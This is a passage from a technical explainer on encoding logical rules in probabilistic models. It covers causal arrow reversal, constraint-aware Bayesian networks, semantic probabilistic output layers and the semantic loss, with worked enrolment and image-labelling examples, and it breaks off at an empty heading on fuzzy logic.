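Pearl's simplest example of the difficulty with arrows has two variables, Fire and Smoke. A network with an arrow from Fire to Smoke multiplies *P*(Fire) by *P*(Smoke | Fire). A network with the opposite arrow multiplies *P*(Smoke) by *P*(Fire | Smoke) and gives the same distribution. Clearing the smoke won't put out the fire, but you can't learn that from how often the two occur together.

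The same is true of the arrow between Probability and Logic. After the reversal, Logic has no parents and a probability of 0.30. Probability depends on Logic, with a probability of 0.4 for students who take Logic and 1 for those who don't. Every state keeps the probability it had before, including the zeros.

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, found a graphical test for when such reversals make no difference. As *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) states the theorem, two graphs represent the same independences if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures. A v-structure consists of two unlinked variables that each have an arrow to the same third variable. The enrolment graph has one, at KR. Reversing either the arrow between Probability and Logic or the arrow between Probability and AI, alone, keeps that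 v-structure and creates no others. Reversing both would create a new one at Probability, where the arrows from AI and Logic would meet. The original graph and the two graphs with a single reversal therefore fit the enrolments equally well.

The three graphs predict different effects when the department makes a change. The table shows the share of students that each graph then places in an impossible state. All three graphs also have arrows from AI and Logic to KR.

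| Change | Probability → Logic and AI | Logic → Probability → AI | AI → Probability → Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Withdraw Probability | 0 | 70% | 67% |
| Withdraw Logic | 18% | 0 | 18% |
| Make AI compulsory | 18% | 18% | 0 |

If the department withdraws Probability, Kisa and colleagues' graph predicts that every student takes Logic and nobody takes AI, so all the rules hold. In the graph with the reversed arrow, withdrawing Probability cuts the link from Logic to Probability, so the share of students taking Logic stays at 30%. The other 70% take neither course, which the rules forbid.

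The graph that Kisa and colleagues draw has the same problem under the other two changes. The rule "Probability or Logic" is symmetrical, but an arrow has a direction. An arrow from Probability to Logic preserves the rule when somebody changes Probability but not when somebody changes Logic. None of the three graphs satisfies the rules under all three changes.

A zero in the data is not necessarily a causal law. Every student in the records took Probability, Logic or both, but that doesn't determine whether any choice would change, or which one, if one of the courses disappeared.

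Data on more students would not help. Pearl writes that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption" that observational studies cannot test. He notes that the influence of a Bayesian prior on a model's parameters tends to fade as data accumulate, while the influence of a causal assumption stays just as strong. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* states a general theorem that, except in rare cases, observations do not determine the answers to questions about actions.

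### Choosing the arrows

An experiment can help choose among the three graphs. If the department withdrew Probability for one term, the graphs would predict different enrolments: 100% in Logic and none in AI, 30% in Logic and none in AI, or 100% in Logic and 67% in AI. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) extends the graphical test to experiments by adding a variable with an arrow into whatever the experiment changes. The experiment can't distinguish graphs that still have the same links and v-structures after this addition. Adding an arrow into Probability gives each of the three graphs a different set of v-structures, so this one experiment is enough to tell them apart.

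Time order can settle the direction of arrows without an experiment. *Causal ASCEND* (2026), a method for genetic data, assumes that a person's genotype may influence which genes are active but not the other way round, since the genotype comes first. Similarly, if students choose Logic in their first year and Probability in their second, the arrow between them must run from Logic to Probability. The arrow between Probability and AI must then run towards AI, because otherwise the arrows from Logic and AI would meet at Probability and form a v-structure that the data exclude.

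It selects the graph in which withdrawing Probability leaves 70% of students in an impossible state. If the timetable works this way, that figure is a useful warning rather than an error. These students skipped Logic in their first year and relied on taking Probability in the second, so the department would have to make an exception for them or let them take Logic late.

Experts can also state directly that a link exists, that it points a certain way or that it is absent. These statements rule out graphs, while the enrolment rules rule out states, so forbidding an arrow from KR to Probability makes no combination of courses impossible. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) notes that most methods take the experts' statements as given and don't work out which question to ask next when experts have little time. In the enrolment example, asking about the arrow between Probability and Logic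 may not settle the whole graph, since the answer "Logic comes first" leaves one possible graph but "Probability comes first" leaves two.

*Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery* (Schubert, Aslanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in how widely used software handles statements about absent links. The flaw affects the PC algorithm, a standard method for learning a graph from data. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link when the pair is independent given some set of other variables, and it records that set. It then uses the recorded sets to find the v-structures. If X and Y are both linked to V but not to each other, and V is not in the set that separated them, the arrows meet at V.

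If the enrolments followed the graph that Kisa and colleagues draw, AI and Logic would be independent given Probability. The algorithm would therefore record Probability as their separating set and correctly conclude that arrows meet at KR but not at Probability.

If an expert tells the software in advance that AI and Logic have no direct link, two popular packages, pcalg and causal-learn, skip the test and proceed as if the separating set were empty. In the enrolment example, they would wrongly make the arrows meet at Probability as well as at KR. A third package, tetrad, ignores pairs with no recorded separating set, so it would miss the v-structure at KR. In both cases, the expert's correct information makes the result worse. In Schubert and colleagues' tests, giving these packages more such knowledge lowered their accuracy in most settings, even when the independence tests made no errors.

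Their own version postpones the tests for links that an expert ruled out, instead of skipping them. By then, the algorithm has removed many other links, so fewer candidate sets remain to check. If it finds no set that separates the pair, it keeps the link despite the expert's statement. They prove the method returns the right result when the expert and the tests are both correct.

A time order can also allow links that should be ruled out. *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (2025) compares sorting variables into successive stages with drawing arrows between groups of variables. A graph of groups can show that two groups both influence a third but have no links between them. An ordering has to place one of the two earlier, which wrongly allows links from it to the other. One of the paper's examples involves two groups of genes, one around the tumour-suppressor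 gene p53 and the other in the Wnt signalling pathway.

Other researchers write the expert's knowledge as logical statements that the evidence can overrule. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026), a language model reads descriptions of the variables and proposes constraints on the graph, though a person can also supply them. The method treats these constraints as assumptions, so it can detect when one conflicts with the independences in the data and drop it.

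*Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026) uses the same type of argumentation system. One assumption attacks another if it implies the other's opposite. An acceptable set of assumptions has no internal conflict, attacks every assumption outside it, and corresponds to one candidate graph together with the independences the set accepts. A logic solver can assign a penalty to each unwanted feature and look for the solution with the lowest total penalty. These penalties are soft rules about graphs and can express much richer knowledge than a list of allowed arrows. However, according to Schubert and colleagues, logic-based methods reach only tens of variables, while methods that learn just the relevant part of a graph reach hundreds or thousands.

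### Rules that don't fit the graph

The enrolment rules fit into the network's tables because each one mentions only a variable and its parents, and leaves the parents free to take any values. One can therefore rewrite each rule as "if the parents are in this group of states, the variable must be in that group". For example, "Probability or Logic" becomes "if no Probability, then Logic". In *Conditional PSDDs*, Shen, Choi and Darwiche (2018) call such rules modular and show that every rule implied by a network's zeros must break down into modular rules.

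Many rules do not fit the graph's existing arrows. Suppose AI and Logic clash in the timetable, so that nobody can take both. In the graph, AI and Logic are independent once we know whether a student takes Probability. For a student who does, the chance of taking both is the chance of AI times the chance of Logic, which is zero only if one of those chances is zero. The tables could therefore obey the new rule only by barring all Probability students from one of the two courses. To rule out only the combination, the graph needs an arrow between AI and Logic.

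With enough such rules, arrows connect nearly every pair of variables. In a ranking of ten items, for instance, the position of the last item depends on the positions of the other nine. If each item is a variable with ten possible positions, the table for the last item has a billion rows, one for each combination of its nine parents' positions, and fewer than 0.4% of these rows can occur.

Pearl's 1988 solution keeps the graph as it is and adds a variable for each rule. The variables in the rule become parents of the added variable, which is true with probability 1 if they satisfy the rule and 0 if they don't. One then conditions on every rule variable being true, as if it had been observed. Kisa and colleagues call this virtual evidence. Applying this method to the independent enrolment model and its three rules produces exactly the same distribution as deleting the impossible states and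 rescaling the remaining probabilities.

The method is correct, but each rule adds a variable and more links, and Kisa and colleagues warn that the resulting network is often too highly connected for exact calculation. Simple counting also no longer gives the best fit, as with the conditioned independent model.

Dechter and Mateescu (2012) point out in *Mixtures of Deterministic-Probabilistic Networks and their AND/OR Search Space* that writing rules as probability tables also makes it hard for a program to draw quick conclusions from them. A program that works with the rules as logical constraints can immediately infer "no AI" and "Logic" from "no Probability".

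They propose a mixed network, which keeps a Bayesian network and a set of constraints side by side. Its distribution is the Bayesian network's distribution conditioned on the constraints, as with virtual evidence, but a program can now process the constraints separately, replace them with simpler equivalent ones and abandon a partial state as soon as it breaks a rule. Another version of the paper, *Mixtures of Deterministic-Probabilistic Networks*, adds experiments in which even forward checking, a weak form of constraint processing, was more effective than adding rule variables. The gain can be exponential when the constraints have few solutions.

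Mixed networks also show how rules affect independence. Constraints appear in the graph as undirected links, and a constraint between two variables can make their causes dependent on each other. This also happens with virtual evidence, where the arrows from both variables meet at a rule variable whose value is known.

Conditioning on the rules does not determine what happens after an action. Suppose the department withdraws Logic. In the graph with arrows from Probability to Logic and AI, 18% of students then take neither Probability nor Logic. If the constraints delete that state and rescale the rest, 82% of the remaining students take AI. This forecast is right if the 18% leave the department. If they stay and take only Probability, 67% of all students take AI. The rule excludes the state in both cases, so only causal knowledge can determine what those students do.

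### Bayesian networks with circuits for tables

Shen and colleagues' structured Bayesian network keeps the arrows of a Bayesian network but replaces its tables with circuits. Its nodes are groups of variables. The arrows express independences between groups in the usual way, but the graph doesn't specify how variables within a group are related. Each group has a conditional PSDD, a circuit that represents a separate distribution over the group's possible states for each situation of its parents.

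A conditional PSDD uses the parents' values to select one of several ordinary PSDDs. In one example, a variable with four values has two Boolean parents. A table would have four rows with three free numbers each, twelve in all. The rules distinguish only two situations, one where at least one parent is true and one where both are false. Each situation allows three of the four values, so its distribution has two free numbers, and the conditional PSDD has four numbers to fit in total. This assumes that parent states in the same situation lead to the same distribution, as the enrolment PSDD did for all students who take Logic.

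The rules attached to each group don't restrict the values of its parents, so the best-fitting parameters come from simple counts, as in an ordinary PSDD. Groups can also have far too many states to list in a table. For example, one node could represent an entire ranking of ten items.

Grouping Probability and Logic into one node, with an arrow to another node for AI and KR, also avoids having to decide whether Probability depends on Logic or Logic on Probability. But the graph alone then cannot be used to predict the effect of withdrawing only one of them.

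Shen and colleagues generated artificial data from random networks over 100 variables with 16 states each, adding random rules that excluded half of a variable's states in each situation. They fitted two models to the same data: a single PSDD compiled from all the rules together, and a structured Bayesian network with the right graph. The single PSDD had 45,618 free parameters on average and the structured network had 648. The structured network predicted new data much better, especially when the training sets were small. The data came from networks with exactly the assumed independences, so the test doesn't measure how much a wrong graph would hurt predictions.

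### The roads of San Francisco

Maps suit these networks because they divide into regions. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with the west side of Los Angeles. The top node contains the streets that connect Santa Monica, Westwood, Venice and Culver City, and each of these regions has its own node below. Westwood divides further into the university campus and Westwood Village. The arrows encode the assumption that once we know which streets a route uses to enter and leave a region, the path inside that region is independent of the path elsewhere.

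Shen, Goyanka and colleagues (2019), in *Structured Bayesian Networks*, applied this to San Francisco. They split the map repeatedly into two regions until the rules for routes inside each small region were easy to compile, then multiplied all the conditional PSDDs into a single circuit. They prove that the circuit's size grows only polynomially if the small regions stay manageable. Their largest map had 10,500 road segments, more than 26 times as many as the largest in earlier work. The network had about 1.7 million numbers, and the final circuit about 8.9 million connections.

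Compiling the circuit took almost three and a half hours on average. The circuit then found the most probable route between two points in about 60 seconds, compared with 607 seconds for a standard method that uses the tables without compiling them. The time saved makes up for the compiling time after about 23 such questions. On the smallest map, with 910 segments, the circuit was about three times as fast as the standard method. Shen and colleagues chose the regions and probabilities at random, so the comparison shows that exact calculation is feasible for a network of this size but doesn't test whether the predicted routes match what drivers do.

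They tested predictions on the 910-segment map, using records of real taxi trips. Given the start, the destination and the first half of a trip, the model had to predict the rest. When the regions grouped intersections that often appeared on the same trip in the data, about 25% of road segments differed between the predicted and the real route, compared with 30% for random regions.

The model also gives probability zero to some taxi routes that the roads allow. To keep the circuit small, it assumes that no route enters the same region twice, so a route that crosses a boundary, follows a street for one block and crosses back has probability zero. With random regions, an average of 59 of the 128 test trips, all made by real taxis, had probability zero. Choosing the regions from the data reduced this to 41, almost a third.

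So they compared routes by similarity instead of the usual score, the model's probability for each route. For training, they split trips that violated the assumption into shorter pieces that each obeyed it.

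## Neural networks whose output layer excludes impossible answers

The enrolment circuit uses the same probabilities for every student, but a neural network that labels photographs needs a different distribution for each photograph. Several research groups have built the rules into the network's last layer, the output layer, which turns what the network has computed about the photograph into an answer. Ahmed, Van den Broeck and colleagues compile the rules into a circuit once, and the network supplies new probabilities for each input.

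### How separate outputs contradict each other

In structured prediction, an answer consists of many connected values, such as all the labels of an image, a ranking or a path across a map. The usual output layer has one yes-or-no output for each label. The outputs share the same description of the input, but each has its own weights, and the layer treats the labels as independent given the input. This is the independent enrolment model, except that the probabilities change with the input.

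Ahmed and colleagues use three labels, cat, dog and animal, with the rule that every cat and every dog is an animal. Five of the eight combinations are legal: "animal" with any choice of cat and dog, and the combination with no labels. Suppose the network gives cat 0.6, dog 0.1 and animal 0.5 for a photograph. A program that reports every label above 0.5 will report cat but not animal. The three impossible combinations have a total probability of 32%.

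### The semantic probabilistic layer

Ahmed and colleagues replace the usual output layer with one that computes

*p*(answer | input) = *q*(answer | input) × *c*(input, answer) ÷ *Z*(input)

Here *q* is a circuit for the learned distribution, and the network computes its parameters for each input. The circuit *c* encodes the rules and equals 1 if the answer satisfies them and 0 otherwise. *Z* is the sum of *q* × *c* over all possible answers, which is the weighted model count with the network's probabilities as weights. The layer therefore conditions on the rules separately for each input. The rules can also vary with the input, because *c* can depend on it. In one pathfinding task, for example, a path may use only connections in the given graph.

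For the photograph, the rule circuit splits the answers into two cases. If there is a cat or a dog, "animal" must be true, and this case contributes (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.32. If there is neither, "animal" can be true or false, and this case contributes 0.4 × 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.36. The normalising sum is 0.68.

Dividing by 0.68 gives the new probabilities. Cat and animal occurred together with probability 0.30 before the division, so cat falls from 0.6 to 0.44, while animal rises from 0.5 to 0.74. The network's uncertainty about "animal" now lowers the probability of "cat". The most probable complete answer is "cat and animal", at 40%, followed by "animal only" and "no labels", at 26% each.

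The program outputs the most probable complete state. Comparing each label's probability with 0.5 instead would give "animal only" here, which satisfies the rules, but in a ranking the same method could leave an item without a position.

### What the circuits must look like

Four properties let a program compute *Z* in one pass instead of listing every answer.

| Property | What it requires | What it buys |
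|---|---|---|
| Smooth | All inputs of a sum cover the same variables | No variable drops out of the total |
| Decomposable | The inputs of a product share no variables | The total of a product is the product of the separate totals |
| Deterministic | For any state, at most one input of a sum is nonzero | An exact search for the most probable state |
| Compatible | Both circuits divide up the variables in the same way | The product of the two circuits is itself a decomposable circuit |

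In the cat example, each product multiplies a part about cats and dogs by a part about animals, so the two parts can be summed separately. The circuit is smooth because it keeps an explicit "animal or not animal" in the case with neither pet. Determinism rules out overlapping branches such as "cat" and "dog", which would count photographs with both pets twice and give 0.71.

Compatibility is a property of *q* and *c* together. If both are smooth and decomposable, and they are compatible with each other, the time to compute *Z* grows at most with the product of their sizes. Compiled decision diagrams such as SDDs already have the first three properties.

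The simplest *q* treats the labels as independent, but then the layer shares a weakness with the conditioned enrolment model. Given a blurred photograph of one pet, it cannot express "a cat or a dog, but not both". A weighted average of several independent models can, with one model for the cat and another for the dog. Such a mixture is compatible with every rule circuit because an independent model can be split along any division of the variables. The mixture is not deterministic, though, so Ahmed and colleagues use a fast approximation to find its most probable answer.

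Ahmed and colleagues also describe a version with one circuit, in which the network sets the branch probabilities of the rule circuit directly. This is close to a PSDD whose probabilities depend on the input. The rules determine how many branch probabilities there are, but copying parts of the circuit adds more without changing the set of possible answers.

### Training with the rules in place

Conditioning a finished model distorted the enrolment shares because the fitting had ignored the rules. The layer avoids this because maximum likelihood training adjusts the weights to make the correct answers in the training data as probable as possible under *p*, which already obeys the rules. For one example, the loss is −ln *q*(correct answer) + ln *Z*. If the photograph shows a cat, this is −ln 0.27 + ln 0.68, or about 0.92.

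The second term changes what the network learns. With independent outputs, the training signal for each label is the gap between the truth and the predicted probability, which is 0.4 for cat and 0.5 for animal. With the layer, the predicted probabilities are 0.44 and 0.74, so the gaps become 0.56 and 0.26. Training then puts more weight on recognising the cat, because once the network does that, the rules supply most of the probability of "animal".

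### The 2022 experiments

Ahmed and colleagues put the layer on top of standard networks and compared it with the same networks with separate outputs, trained with or without a penalty for breaking the rules. In the first task, the network is given a 4 × 4 grid with a third of its connections missing and must mark the shortest path between two points. The dataset has 1,600 such grids. The second task uses 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and the network must predict a person's ranking of four kinds from their ranking of the other six. In the third, the network must find the path with the lowest total weight across a 12 × 12 map from the video game Warcraft II, using only the picture.

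| Task | Measure | Separate outputs | Best training penalty | Semantic probabilistic layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | Exactly right | 5.6% | 30.1% | 37.6% |
| | Valid | 7.0% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Sushi rankings | Exactly right | 1.0% | 18.2% | 20.8% |
| | Valid | 2.7% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Warcraft paths | Exactly right | 55.0% | 59.4% | 78.2% |
| | Valid | 56.9% | 61.2% | 100% |

Picking one of the 24 legal rankings at random would be right 4.2% of the time. The network with separate outputs does worse, mainly because it seldom produces a ranking. Most of the improvement from 1.0% to 20.8% comes from producing legal answers, and the penalty achieves nearly all of it.

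On the Warcraft maps, the layer rules out invalid paths but makes the remaining mistakes harder to detect. The network with separate outputs is wrong on 45% of maps, but on 43% its path is visibly broken, so a simple check would catch the mistake. The network with the layer is wrong on only 22%, but all of its wrong paths are valid, so the same check would miss them. Ahmed and colleagues report that these paths have a cost close to that of the best path. The layer would be less attractive in a task where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

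Papers on other methods have since reported much higher scores on these maps. *A-NeSI* (2022) lists 97.2% for I-MLE and 98.96% for its own best version, against 78.2% for the layer. On 30 × 30 maps, I-MLE still gets 93.7%, and the layer does not finish in the time allowed. But the networks in these other methods have an easier task, because they estimate the cost of each tile and leave the path to Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path procedure. As *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) explains, the layer's network has to predict the whole path from the picture, and its paths move in four directions instead of eight. The comparison is good evidence for using an exact search algorithm where one exists, but weaker evidence about which way of enforcing rules is better. Among networks that predict the path directly, CASPER reached 78.7% in 2026, in tests where the semantic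 probabilistic layer timed out.

### Layers for particular kinds of rules

Some layers avoid the normalising sum by not producing a distribution over complete answers. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) describes a layer for class hierarchies that raises each class's output to the highest value among that class and its subclasses. In the photograph example, the output for animal rises to 0.6, the output for cat. Whatever threshold the user picks, the answer can't include cat without animal.

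Taking the maximum of a class's output and its subclasses' outputs causes trouble in training. If the network gives a photograph of a horse 0.3 for cat and 0.1 for animal, the layer reports 0.3 for animal. An ordinary training loss would then raise the animal score by raising cat, and the network's own animal output would not be adjusted. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz use a loss that, when scoring animal, ignores subclasses the photograph does not belong to, so training lowers cat and raises animal.

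This network beat the best earlier methods on 20 standard datasets. Ahmed and colleagues then compared their semantic probabilistic layer with it on 12 of these, which cover gene functions, medical images, microalgae and emails, with between 56 and 4,130 classes. Their layer got the complete set of labels right more often on 11 datasets and about equally often on the twelfth. On the microalgae, it scored 58.7%, compared with 48.2% for the other network. Both methods always obey the hierarchy, so modelling how labels go together seems to help even when every answer is already valid. On the gene data, though, both methods got fewer than one case in twelve completely right.

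Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz extend their layer to rules with several conditions, some of them negative, such as "an abdominal image that shows neither the middle nor the upper part shows the lower part." They call this version CCN, for coherent-by-construction network. No class may depend on its own absence through a chain of rules. CCN starts from the network's predictions and adds the smallest set of classes that satisfies all the rules, in time proportional to the number of rules. Since it only adds classes, it cannot enforce a rule that two classes exclude each other.

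CCN+ accepts any propositional rule. As *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) describes it, the user puts the labels in order, and a compiler rewrites each rule so that earlier labels determine later ones. The layer then adjusts the outputs one by one. The layer depends on the order chosen. If "cat" comes first, the compiler writes the rule as "if cat, then animal", and the layer enforces it by raising the output for "animal". If "animal" comes first, the compiler writes "if no animal, then no cat", and the layer lowers the output for "cat". Choosing the order is similar to choosing the direction of an arrow in a Bayesian network.

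| Treatment of the photograph | Cat | Dog | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Conditioning on the rules | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| Adjusting, with cat first | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Adjusting, with animal first | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Like CASPER, CCN+ guarantees that its reported answer is legal, but it does not produce a distribution over legal states. Sampling each label independently with the probabilities in the third row would give "cat" without "animal" 24% of the time.

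MultiplexNet, another layer from 2022, does give a distribution, but it needs the rules written as a list of alternatives. For the photograph, the list has two entries, "animal" and "no cat and no dog", and the network learns how to weight them. Ahmed and colleagues object that the list for their pathfinding tasks would contain trillions of entries.

### Rules that define the answer

DeepProbLog, a programming language from KU Leuven in Belgium, uses logical rules to connect a neural network's perceptual outputs to a conclusion. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) extends ProbLog, a language in which a programmer writes facts with probabilities and logical rules that derive further facts. It adds one construct, the neural predicate, whose probabilities come from a neural network.

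DeepProbLog's main example is adding two handwritten digits. The neural predicate "digit" takes an image and returns a probability for each number from 0 to 9. A single rule defines the sum of two images as the sum of their digits. Suppose the first image is a 0 with probability 0.8 and a 1 with probability 0.1, and the second is a 0 with probability 0.2 and a 1 with probability 0.6. Two combinations add up to 1, so the probability of that sum is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50. For larger programs, DeepProbLog finds the rules relevant to the question, turns them into a logical formula, compiles it into an SDD and evaluates the resulting circuit.

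The same circuit also supports training. The training data contain only pairs of images and their sums, without labels for the individual digits. If the correct sum is 1, raising the probability that the first image is a 0 raises the answer's probability at a rate of 0.6, while raising the probability that it is a 1 raises it at a rate of only 0.2. Training therefore pushes the network towards reading the first image as a 0. Over many pairs, the network learns to recognise individual digits. It also works for longer numbers without further training. In the original *DeepProbLog* (2018) paper, the program for longer numbers differs only in rules that multiply by ten and add the next digit.

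Ahmed and colleagues point out that, in DeepProbLog, the network sets only the probabilities at the circuit's inputs. The digits are independent given the images, and adding parameters to link them isn't straightforward. *DeepGraphLog for Layered Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) separates perception from logic less strictly. Its neural predicates can be graph neural networks, which work on objects and the relations between them, so neural and logical steps can alternate.

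### Positions on a map

A pedestrian's position is a pair of real numbers, and the impossible positions are areas such as buildings. To exclude them, the layer has to replace the normalising sum with an integral over the permitted area. Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues do this in *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) for areas that linear inequalities can describe, including areas with several separate obstacles. One of their examples is a square with sides of length 2 that contains a forbidden triangle of area 0.5. Under a uniform density over the square, the normalising integral is 3.5 ÷ 4 = 0.875.

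Integrating the density over the permitted area for every input would slow training. The probabilistic algebraic layer avoids this by making the density a polynomial whose coefficients come from the network. The integral is then a weighted sum, Σ *λᵢηᵢ*, where *λᵢ* are the coefficients and *ηᵢ* are the integrals of the separate terms over that area. The *ηᵢ* do not depend on the input, so a program can compute them once, before training. This took 17 seconds on a graphics processor for the most complicated polynomial and map in the study.

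Kurscheidt and colleagues tested the layer on drone recordings of people, bicycles and cars on the Stanford campus. They marked the inaccessible areas of two scenes by hand. Given five points of a trajectory, the models had to predict where it went next. A network without rules, whose output is a mixture of bell curves, put about 20% of its probability on inaccessible areas in one scene and 15% in the other. DeepSeaProbLog, an extension of DeepProbLog to continuous quantities, put 49% and 36% there. Kurscheidt and colleagues explain that its training raises the probability that the constraint holds but doesn't guarantee it. Their layer put none there, and it also gave the real trajectories a higher probability density.

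The benefit was smaller when the models described all trajectories together instead of predicting individual ones. In that test, the models without built-in rules broke the rules less than 2% of the time and fit the data similarly well to the models with them. In both tests, the output was a single position with two coordinates. The method requires a lot of computation as the number of coordinates grows, and it has to approximate curved boundaries with straight lines.

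### Rules over time

The number of possible state sequences multiplies with each step. In *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models*, De Smet, Venturato and colleagues (2024) assume that each state depends only on the one before, and they write rules for single steps. Their program keeps a collection of sampled states. For each one, it computes the exact distribution of the next state under the rules and samples from it. Sampling makes the probabilities of long sequences approximate, but every sampled step obeys the rules.

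They tested this in MiniHack, a simple dungeon game on a grid. In one task, a model had to draw a series of images in which a character follows a list of moves. A separate program then read the character's position from the images. On a 10 × 10 grid, the model with rules put the character in the right place 89.6% of the time, compared with 30.6% for a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The transformer's images were closer to the real ones pixel by pixel, though. The model with rules can score below 100% because the rules govern its internal record of the position, but a neural network still draws the image.

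Users can also add rules after training. When De Smet and colleagues forbade the area to the right of the starting point, the character stayed in place whenever the next move on the list would have taken it there, and then followed the remaining moves.

The second task comes closer to testing Darwiche's claim about robustness, because the conditions change after training. The models had to predict whether enemies would kill the character. De Smet and colleagues wrote down the rules for movement and damage, and a network learned how the enemies behave. All the training games had one enemy, ten steps and a 10 × 10 grid. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on games where the character dies and the accuracy on games where it survives.

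| Grid | Steps | Enemies | Transformer | Model with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 (as in training) | 10 | 1 | 75.7% | 64.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 2 | 68.6% | 78.1% |
| 10 × 10 | 20 | 1 | 50.4% | 67.7% |
| 10 × 10 | 20 | 2 | 16.1% | 57.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 10 | 1 | 78.5% | 57.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 10 | 2 | 67.9% | 75.6% |
| 15 × 15 | 20 | 1 | 50.5% | 71.9% |
| 15 × 15 | 20 | 2 | 41.5% | 77.1% |

The transformer did better under the training conditions and when only the grid changed. With more enemies or longer games, the model with rules did better every time, often by a wide margin. The rules held in all eight settings, so the results support the claim for cases where the world changes but its rules do not.

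*Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses these models to learn part of the rules. A planning language fixes the general form of an action, which can make some facts true and others false. The network learns the details, for instance that an agent is holding an object after picking it up.

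## The case for teaching rules as a training penalty

An output layer that excludes impossible answers assumes that its rules have no exceptions, but most rules people write down have some. A department may require Probability before AI and still let a transfer student who learned probability elsewhere take AI. A hard rule gives that student's record probability zero. The probability of a dataset is the product of the probabilities of its records, so this one record makes the probability of the whole dataset zero, whatever the model's parameters are.

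Soft rules make violations unlikely but not impossible. Applying them as a penalty during training lets the network learn from unlabelled examples, and the finished network runs without a logic solver or a circuit.

### Rules with weights

*Markov logic networks* (Richardson and Domingos, 2006) attaches a weight *w* to each rule. Each violation multiplies a state's score by e to the power of −*w*, and dividing that score by the total over all states gives the state's probability. The table applies this to the independent enrolment model, with the same *w* for all three rules.

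| Weight *w* of each rule | Probability on states that break a rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.7% |
| 1 | 7.2% |
| 2 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.0008% |
| Infinite | 0 |

A student who takes only AI breaks two rules, so that state loses the factor twice. As *w* goes to infinity, the rules become hard and the result is the conditioned distribution.

Markov logic rules can also describe whole classes of objects. One of the paper's examples is the rule that people without friends smoke, which has a weight of 2.3. Each friendless non-smoker makes a situation about ten times less probable (e to the power of 2.3 is about 10), so situations with many exceptions are much less probable than those with a few. If a model contains only the rule "if A, then B", the probability of B given A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*w*), where *w* is the rule's weight. A weight of 4.6 therefore allows about one exception in a hundred.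 When rules share variables, a weight doesn't correspond to one probability, and Richardson and Domingos recommend learning the weights from data.

Richardson and Domingos tested weighted rules on their own department at the University of Washington. Four volunteers wrote 96 rules about it, such as "each student has at most one advisor" and "if a student is an author of a paper, so is the advisor". Most were typically but not always true, and they contradicted each other. If they were hard rules, no state would satisfy them all, so there would be nothing left to condition on. With weights, they still define a distribution. Richardson and Domingos report that combining logic and probability predicted who advised whom better than using either alone.

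Markov logic keeps the weighted rules in the model, so answering a question means summing over states or approximating that sum by sampling. A training penalty uses the rules only while the network learns.

### The gradient of the semantic loss

In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues defined the semantic loss as minus the logarithm of the weighted model count. The loss is about 0.26 when the network's outputs are the four course shares.

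Training changes the network in the direction that lowers the loss. For each output, the network computes a score, and the sigmoid function turns the score into a probability. The push on each score, which is the negative derivative of the semantic loss with respect to that score, equals the output's probability given the rules minus its current probability.

| Course | Network's probability | Probability given the rules | Push on the score |
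|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.98 | +0.16 |
| Logic | 0.30 | 0.34 | +0.04 |
| AI | 0.67 | 0.71 | +0.04 |
| KR | 0.34 | 0.29 | −0.05 |

The penalty raises the predicted probability that a student takes AI, because the rules hold 82% of the time for students who take it and 68% of the time for those who don't. One rule allows AI only for students who take the Probability course, but the network already assigns a high probability to that course. Taking AI also meets the prerequisite for KR.

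Training minimizes the network's ordinary loss plus the semantic loss multiplied by a weight that the user chooses. In the enrolment example, the ordinary loss pulls each output back towards its observed share. With equal weight on the two losses, the rules hold 86% of the time after training, and Probability has a 90% share, compared with 82% in the data.

A finite weight in Markov logic leaves room for exceptions to a rule, while the semantic loss reaches zero only when the rules always hold. A model trained with this loss allows exceptions only to the extent that the labelled data outweigh the penalty. Exceptions are therefore a more direct argument for weighted rules than for the semantic loss.

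When the rules have few solutions, a program can compute the loss by listing them. Otherwise, it compiles the rules into a circuit. *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization* (2022) notes that computing the gradient, or the probability that the rules hold, then takes time proportional to the circuit's size. The user can discard the circuit after training, whereas a semantic probabilistic layer needs its circuits for every new input.

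Language models need a further approximation. They produce text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the earlier ones, so a single pass through a circuit no longer gives the probability that the output satisfies the rules. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) draws a sample from the model, approximates the distribution near that sample with one that treats the pieces as independent, and computes the semantic loss for that approximation.

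### Fuzzy logic and the wording of a rule

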